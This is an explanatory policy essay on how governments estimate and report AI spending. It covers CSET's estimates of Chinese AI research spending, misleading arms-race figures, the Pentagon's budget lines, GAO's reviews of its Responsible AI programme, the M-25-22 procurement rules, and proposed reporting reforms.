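For applied research and development, Acharya and Arnold read 40 calls for proposals from the National Key R&D Programmes, which described 594 sub-projects. Of these, 22 met a strict definition of AI, and 85 met a generous one that included robotics and "smart" systems. The calls did not give a budget for each sub-project, so Acharya and Arnold divided each programme's money equally among its sub-projects. This gave AI shares of 3% and 13%. They lowered the second to 10% because many of the robotics and "smart" projects probably spent most of their money on hardware.

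The defence estimate was mostly guesswork. The ministry had left 308.8 billion yuan of science spending unexplained. Acharya and Arnold treated this whole sum as the upper limit for military science spending, and assumed that about 60% of it was R&D and that AI's share was similar to its share of civilian research.

| Type of R&D | Total (billion yuan) | AI share | AI spending ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
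| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.09–0.29 |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 1.6–5.4 |
| Defence | up to 185 | 1–10% | 0.3–2.7 |
| Total | | | 2.0–8.4 |

Using 10% instead of 13% for applied research lowered the top of the range by about $1.6 billion, almost as much as the entire low estimate for civilian research. Acharya and Arnold say they have very low certainty about the total and ask readers to rely only on its order of magnitude.

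Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American non-profit, say that the two programmes account for only about 10% of China's non-defence R&D, and that a similarly detailed analysis of the other 90% is unlikely (quoted in Conservative Daily News, 2020). If AI's share of the other 90% were twice as high as in the two programmes, the civilian estimate would almost double.

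American agencies planned to spend about $5 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020, including $4 billion at the Defense Department. China's spending in 2018 could have been anywhere from 40% to 170% of that amount. Acharya and Arnold reasonably conclude that China was probably not spending dramatically more, but their figures don't show which country spent more.

Estimates for recent years are even less certain. Fonteneau and colleagues, writing in 2025, do not cover China and still refer to the 2019 CSET study. They describe it as a 2023 blog post, which makes it seem four years newer than it is.

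In mid-2025, Bank of America analysts forecast that AI capital spending in China would reach up to $98 billion that year, including about $56 billion from the government. The government figure is 7 to 28 times CSET's estimate for 2018, but this is weak evidence of growth because the newer figure is a forecast of spending on assets such as data centres, which CSET's count of research leaves out. For 2026, the chip data are better evidence of China's position than these spending estimates, although they don't show the state's role.

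### Announced money and raised money

China also supports AI through government guidance funds. An official body puts some money into a fund and tries to attract much more from investors. The fund then buys stakes in companies. By the end of 2018, China had more than 1,000 of these funds. Their targets totalled over $1.7 trillion, but they had only $584 billion in committed capital.

Acharya and Arnold estimated how much of this could have reached AI in 2018:

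| Step | Amount ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| Targets of 48 funds that might invest in AI | 628 |
| Raised so far, at most a third | 209 |
| Invested in 2018, at a fast rate of 20% a year | about 40 |
| Invested in AI | 2–8 |

At most 1.3% of the announced money went to AI in 2018, and even that estimate rests on generous assumptions. Little of it was research spending, because the companies could also use the money for factories, sales or offices. Acharya and Arnold liken it to private investment in AI businesses, so a fair comparison would also have to include American venture capital.

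Stanford HAI cites a figure of $184 billion for guidance funds' investment in AI firms between 2000 and 2023, which seems high next to CSET's estimate for 2018. China's central government began to promote the funds around 2014. If nearly all the money came after that, it would average about $18 billion a year, more than twice the upper end of that estimate. The funds may have invested much more in later years, or Stanford HAI's figure may include money that AI firms spent on other things.

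### Exchange rates, purchasing power and state-owned firms

Acharya and Arnold converted yuan into dollars at the exchange rate of 6.9 to 1, but researchers' pay and office rents are lower in China, so the same money buys more research there. If 4 yuan buys as much research in China as $1 buys in the United States, CSET's range would rise from $2.0–8.4 billion to $3.4–14.4 billion, and China could have spent almost three times the American plan.

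Applying the same conversion to all the spending would be a mistake, because lower wages in China don't make imported chips cheaper for its laboratories. If salaries and other local costs made up 60% of the spending and imported equipment 40%, the range would be $2.8–12.0 billion. Even that range could be too high if export controls force Chinese buyers to pay more than the world price for chips.

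Exchange rates can also change the comparison even when no country's spending changes. Fonteneau and colleagues convert other countries' figures into euros at each year's average rate. If the euro rose by 10% against the dollar, their total for the United States would fall from €314 billion to €285 billion.

Whether state-owned firms count as public can reverse a ranking of countries by public investment in AI. In a hypothetical example, one country's ministries spend 5 billion on AI and its state-owned firms spend 10 billion. A rival's ministries spend 8 billion, and it has no state-owned firms. The first country ranks behind the rival if only ministries count, but ahead, with 15 billion, if state-owned firms count too. Guidance funds make public and private investment even harder to separate, because some of the outside capital they attract comes from state-owned firms.

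### How weak figures become claims about an arms race

In July 2018, the US Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson estimated that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would grow to at least $70 billion by 2020. That implies growth of 80% a year. Jamieson did not publish a method or say that the money was public or for research.

In one example from Acharya and Arnold, a 2019 opinion article in The Hill compared the $70 billion figure with the $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research. The resulting ratio of more than 17 to 1 compares all AI spending in China with only military research in the United States. CSET estimated that China spent at most $2.7 billion on military AI research in 2018, less than the Pentagon planned to spend.

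Conservative Daily News made a similar mistake in its article on the study by Colvin and colleagues, reporting that China had spent $60 billion on non-defence AI research in 2018. The passage it then quoted gives $60 billion as the total for all non-defence R&D, which is at least ten times CSET's estimate for the AI part.

Partial figures can also support alarming claims. In an article describing a later CSET study of more than 18,300 public contracts from the Chinese armed forces, the South China Morning Post reported that China's military could be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more. Because secret contracts were missing, any total for the Chinese military required an assumption about how much the public records left out. The American total is also uncertain, so the claim could easily be true or false depending on how each country's AI spending is defined.

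Such uncertainty can push spending up even if neither side wants to get ahead. Suppose two rivals each spend 5 billion on AI, and each knows only that the other's spending is between 40% and 170% of its own. If both match the highest plausible figure, each will spend 8.5 billion, and if they do the same again, each will spend over 14 billion. Each can then cite the other's increase as proof that its fears were justified. This model is simple, since governments have other reasons to spend on AI, but it shows why quoting only the top of a range can be harmful.

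### The case for using rough figures

Governments have to set budgets and export controls before better data on AI spending exist, and a rough estimate can be enough to reject a bad claim. China's civilian R&D spending and the highest estimate of its military R&D spending came to about $90 billion in 2018. The government would have had to devote 22% of that total to AI research to spend $20 billion on it. In the two programmes that CSET examined, AI's share was 1–13%, even under the most generous definition. Acharya and Arnold could therefore say with some confidence that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research, although they couldn't say whether it was spending $2 billion or $8 billion.

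Similarly, Epoch AI's chip estimates give the United States seven times China's computing capacity. If they had missed half of China's capacity, the United States would still have more than three times as much. The data can therefore support a policy that depends on a large US lead, but not one that depends on the lead being exactly sevenfold.

Rough figures are also more useful for forecasting if the method stays the same. If a keyword search finds about half of a ministry's AI contracts every year, the total is far too low, but its growth rate is about right. The forecaster only has to check that the search still finds about half, for example by reading a small random sample of contracts each year.

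## How the counts distort oversight, and ways to report them better

Legislators, auditors and regulators use spending figures to decide what deserves their attention. All of them can miss AI that is embedded in larger programmes, because these figures often don't show it.

US congressional committees control defence money mainly through named budget items. The Pentagon needs their approval to reprogramme more than a set amount, which means moving it away from the purpose Congress funded. The fiscal 2026 explanatory statement, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, sets that threshold at $15 million. Suppose the drone ministry works under a similar rule and its airframes cost 20 million more than planned. If the 30 million for testing the autonomy had its own line, the ministry would need approval to take 20 million from it. If the whole drone were a single line, the ministry could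 take the money without asking, and legislators would see no change because the programme would still cost 1,000 million.

The Pentagon's reporting rules make spending on embedded AI harder to track. Its offices must report their IT spending, including AI projects, but GAO found in 2022 that the rules exempt technology inside weapons because it is "not readily identifiable in the budget". Offices that don't have to report this spending have little reason to keep the records that would make it identifiable. The Pentagon's 2021 inventory found 685 budget accounts with AI in them, but only 135 of these AI activities had appeared in the IT budget submission.

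Auditors with limited staff tend to start with the largest sums. In the drone programme, they would audit the airframes first and the autonomy testing joint last. Senior officials have a similar problem. Bloomberg Tax's *Pentagon's Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has little guarantee that the research the armed services fund from their own budgets matches the department's priorities.

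Regulators sometimes use cost to decide whom a rule covers. In 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing. The bill valued the computing at market prices, which made it harder for developers to understate their costs. But if computing had become cheaper, an equally capable model trained a few years later for $60 million would have fallen below the cost threshold.

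### Targets and relabelling

Suppose the legislature tells the drone ministry to spend at least 400 million on AI. The ministry currently reports 170 million, counting only the identifiable parts. It could meet the target by spending another 230 million on AI or, at almost no cost, by adopting the EU's 40% tag, which would count the same drone as 400 million of AI spending. An evaluator who looked only at the totals would conclude that the target had worked, even if the ministry had changed only its counting method.

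Clear evidence of officials doing this for an AI target is hard to find, but auditors have documented something similar in climate spending. The EU aimed to spend 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action, and the European Commission reported that it had just met the target by spending €216 billion. In 2022 the European Court of Auditors concluded that the Commission had overstated the total by at least €72 billion, mostly in agriculture, and that the real share was about 13%. Officials had applied generous tags to farm payments that did little for the climate, and the target gave them no reason to be stricter, but this doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

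The same thing could happen with the Pentagon's AI figures. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) describes the $13.4 billion as the department's first dedicated budget line for AI and autonomy. Aerial drones account for $9.4 billion, or 70%, of that amount. An official could increase next year's AI total by moving more aircraft into the category. Real growth and relabelling can also occur together. HigherGov, a company that summarises Pentagon budget documents, describes the 2026 request for one AI and autonomy project as a "realignment and expansion", so some of any increase may be money previously budgeted elsewhere.

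### Lists of AI uses

Civilian agencies in the United States also publish inventories of their AI uses, which White House rules from 2025 require at least once a year, according to the National Law Review. Agencies must also report their risk determinations for high-impact AI and any waivers from the minimum safeguards. Ramos (2026), in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, reports that the 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before.

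An inventory can include a chatbot that came free with other software, which a search of contracts would probably miss. But the entries describe what systems do without giving their cost. The federal agency for Medicare and Medicaid uses about 250 models to help review 4–5 million claims a day, and any one of them could count the same as a tool that summarises meetings. The doubling of entries in one year is therefore poor evidence that spending doubled. Agencies may also have become better at listing what they already had.

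GAO's first major audit of the inventories, in December 2023, covered 23 agencies, 20 of which had reported about 1,200 uses in total. GAO made 35 recommendations on the inventories and other AI requirements. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) cites that audit as evidence that the lists were incomplete or inaccurate. The largest omission is deliberate, since the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. When GAO reviewed the inventories of agencies that used generative AI in 2025, it could examine only 11 of the 12 it had selected, because the other was the Pentagon.

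Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest an outside check. They ran an AI-text detector on more than 3,000 public documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. Four of the ten showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing by 2026, compared with almost none in 2021. The method works without the government's cooperation, and a positive result might justify asking an agency why its inventory lists no writing tools. But it detects only AI-assisted writing, not other uses of AI such as the software in a drone. Detectors also make mistakes, and the company that makes this one helped to fund the study.

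### GAO's October 2026 review of the Pentagon

The Pentagon calls its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". On 14 October 2026 GAO published a review of how well the department was putting it into practice. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) writes the guidance, while the armed services and defence agencies do much of the work and have to find the staff and resources for it. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO, who had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the research and engineering chief.

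Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. They were still collecting information and said the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The 378 uses can't be compared with the 685 budget accounts from 2021, because one account may pay for several uses or only part of one.

GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each, including automatic target recognition. In EconoTimes's account of the answers, four of the ten said that no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI principles. Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three didn't know. Six had identified operational risks and four had not.

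Ten hand-picked cases can't show how common these gaps are, as GAO warns. The survey also took place in mid-2025, before the department's January 2026 strategy called for an "AI first" force and said that Responsible AI should use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The pressure to move quickly has therefore probably grown since the survey.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes further details from GAO's report. The Marine Corps could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified systems, and the Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models were not transparent. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter.

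The office responsible is also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that it had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the current reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished. The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage.

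### Comparing oversight with deployment

A legislator might reasonably ask how much the Pentagon spends on overseeing AI for every dollar it spends on using it. One research budget line comes close to providing the first number. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* describes a line that paid for Responsible AI tools, assurance software and guidance:

| Fiscal year | Amount ($ millions) |
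|---|---|
| 2023, actual | 12.4 |
| 2024, actual | 13.0 |
| 2025, enacted | 9.3 |
| 2026, requested | 0 |

The $9.3 million for 2025 is about 0.5% of the $1.8 billion that the Pentagon reportedly counted as AI that year. Programmes also pay for their own tests, so this percentage is not the share of AI money spent on oversight. Staff costs would be hard to add, because the department had not fully identified its AI workforce when GAO last reported on it.

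The zero for 2026 is even easier to misread. The budget description attributes the change to consolidating and realigning the work, so some or all of the money may have moved to another line. FedScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion for a new AI Arsenal* reports a $29.5 billion request for AI computing in 2027. Comparing the zero with that request would mix different years and assume that the work ended when its budget line did. The unfilled posts and the lapsed council are better evidence of weak oversight than any ratio outsiders can currently calculate.

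### What M-25-22 requires

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set the main rules for civilian purchases of AI in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum requires contract terms that let agencies regularly monitor and evaluate the systems they buy. Independent evaluations must use data that the supplier cannot access. Where practicable, agencies should also periodically weigh a system's value against its risks and running costs. The rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to extensions of older contracts.

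Much embedded AI falls outside the memo:

- Common commercial products with AI inside, such as a word processor that suggests text, are exempt if they have substantial other uses.
- AI that a contractor chooses to use without being told to is exempt.
- Components of national security systems are exempt, which would cover the drone's autonomy software.

The first exemption spares agencies from reviewing every spelling checker, but it could also cover GSA's maintenance software, which included a chatbot nobody had requested. Vought tells agencies to consider requiring suppliers to announce new AI features. This would help in such cases, but agencies do not have to do it.

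The memo also required GSA to set up an online repository where agencies could share contract clauses and negotiated prices. Only the executive branch can see it, so it would not help Congress or outside analysts directly. Its usefulness also depends on agencies having something to share. In 2026 GAO recommended that four agencies, including GSA, require their officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically. The memo doesn't require agencies to record how much of each contract is for AI or to publish a total.

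### Ways to report AI spending better

Some possible reforms already exist in part:

| Reform | Position in the United States |
|---|---|
| AI field in contract records | Proposal; M-25-22 does not require one |
| Budget display for AI | The Pentagon gave AI totals in its 2026 and 2027 requests |
| Whole-programme and AI-only figures together | Proposal |
| Separate lines for testing and assurance | One small Pentagon line, with no money requested for 2026 |
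| Published ranges | Some researchers publish them; official totals rarely have them |
| Confidential reporting of classified sums | Congress sees secret budgets, but the 2021 AI inventory left them out |
| Independent audit of tags | Auditors do this occasionally |

Contract records could include an AI field, where the buyer would mark whether a purchase includes AI and estimate how much of the price is for AI. At five minutes per contract, filling it in for 100,000 contracts a year would take about 8,300 hours, or the work of roughly five people. The field would still identify AI purchases if officials switched from "artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" in their descriptions. But buyers often don't know what to enter, and suppliers may refuse to break down their prices. A yes-or-no field would be quicker to fill in, but the full price of a drone that includes AI would then count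 as AI spending.

Under a required budget display, agencies would publish a table of AI spending with each budget request, using the same definition every year. The Pentagon's existing table of research programmes cost about $40,000 to prepare, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The more detailed baseline for tracking reprogramming cost about $226,000, according to the Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026). An AI display would cost more than either at first, because officials would have to estimate AI's share of larger programmes, which no database records. That cost would still be tiny compared with the spending covered. The greater danger is that the table would look precise but rest on guesses, or would count the full cost of every drone as AI spending.

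**Governments could report a programme's total cost alongside the part spent on AI.** For the drone, the ministry would report a programme of 1,000 million, including 170 million of identifiable AI. Legislators could see both the spending that depends on AI and the spending on AI itself, and would easily notice a switch to a generous tag. The Pentagon's total for the 2025 defence budget and the one in Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024) differ more than tenfold. If both were in the same official table, few readers would mistake one for the other. Calculating the AI portion requires a cost breakdown, so governments could start with their largest programmes. This reform would probably do more good for its cost than the others, although journalists might still quote only the larger number.

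**Separate lines for testing and assurance.** A separate line would protect the drone's 30 million for testing from unnoticed cuts. It would also make the money an easy target for anyone looking for savings, and officials could meet a spending minimum by moving ordinary quality checks into the line. LawAI notes that the 2026 defence policy act requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. That framework could help officials agree on what counts as assurance, but it does not create a budget for testing.

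The ministry could publish a range of 170–270 million, with a note that the higher figure includes half the sensors. This takes almost no extra work once someone has made the estimate. But campaigners and suppliers will quote whichever end suits them, and officials can make the range dishonestly narrow. Ranges would be more useful if governments used the lower end to judge whether spending targets had been met, which would remove much of the reward for generous tagging.

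**Confidential reporting of classified sums.** The Pentagon could send a full breakdown to the cleared members and staff of congressional committees and publish only a total, much as the government has done with the national intelligence budget since 2007. But a few people with clearance would have to check all the classifications, and the public would have to trust them. If very few secret programmes used AI, even the total could reveal too much.

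Independent auditors can check a ministry's AI tags by reading a random sample of the tagged items. Suppose the ministry reports 2,000 million of AI investment across 500 items of similar size, and auditors read a random 50. If they find that 30% of the sample's reported value isn't AI investment, the best estimate for the whole is 1,400 million. At two days per item, reading the sample would take 100 working days. The auditors would also need to sample untagged items to find AI investment the ministry missed. The results would depend on the rule for attributing investment to AI, so the ministry and the auditors should agree on that rule beforehand.

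### The burden of reporting

Some officials object that such requirements slow useful projects. When the White House (2025) announced M-25-22 and its companion memo, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, said agencies were falling behind on AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The objection is strongest for small projects. A report that takes 40 hours at 100 an hour costs 4,000, which is 4% of a 100,000 chatbot trial but 0.0004% of the drone programme. A hospital team that has to complete ten forms for a small trial may abandon the trial.

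AI might reduce the burden of writing reports. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* quotes Michael's hope that AI could draft an annual report in five hours instead of 200. But drafting a spending report is easier than getting the figures for it. If the aircraft maker never told the ministry how much it paid for the autonomy software, a language model can't find out by reading the ministry's files. Faster drafting could make matters worse if officials used it to produce confident explanations of unchecked figures.

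### Why risk does not follow cost

Exempting projects below a certain price would protect small projects and leave out little of the total spending, but it is a bad rule for safety. An official could use a chatbot that cost the agency $1 to help decide who receives benefits. The Pentagon's AI Arsenal would cost tens of billions of dollars, but most of that is for computing infrastructure, which carries little risk until someone decides what to run on it. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he similarly warned that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

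Cost is still useful to overseers, because expensive programmes can waste more public money and a large training budget is one sign that a model may have new and dangerous abilities. But governments need a separate test to decide which systems to examine for safety. American rules for civilian agencies already include one. They class AI as high-impact, regardless of price, if its output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, someone's safety, rights, or access to housing or credit.

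A government could therefore use a price threshold for detailed financial reports and a risk threshold for testing and monitoring. The drone ministry would have to report its 170 million of AI spending because the programme is large. It would also have to test the autonomy software, even if the contractor had supplied it for free, because a mistake could kill someone.
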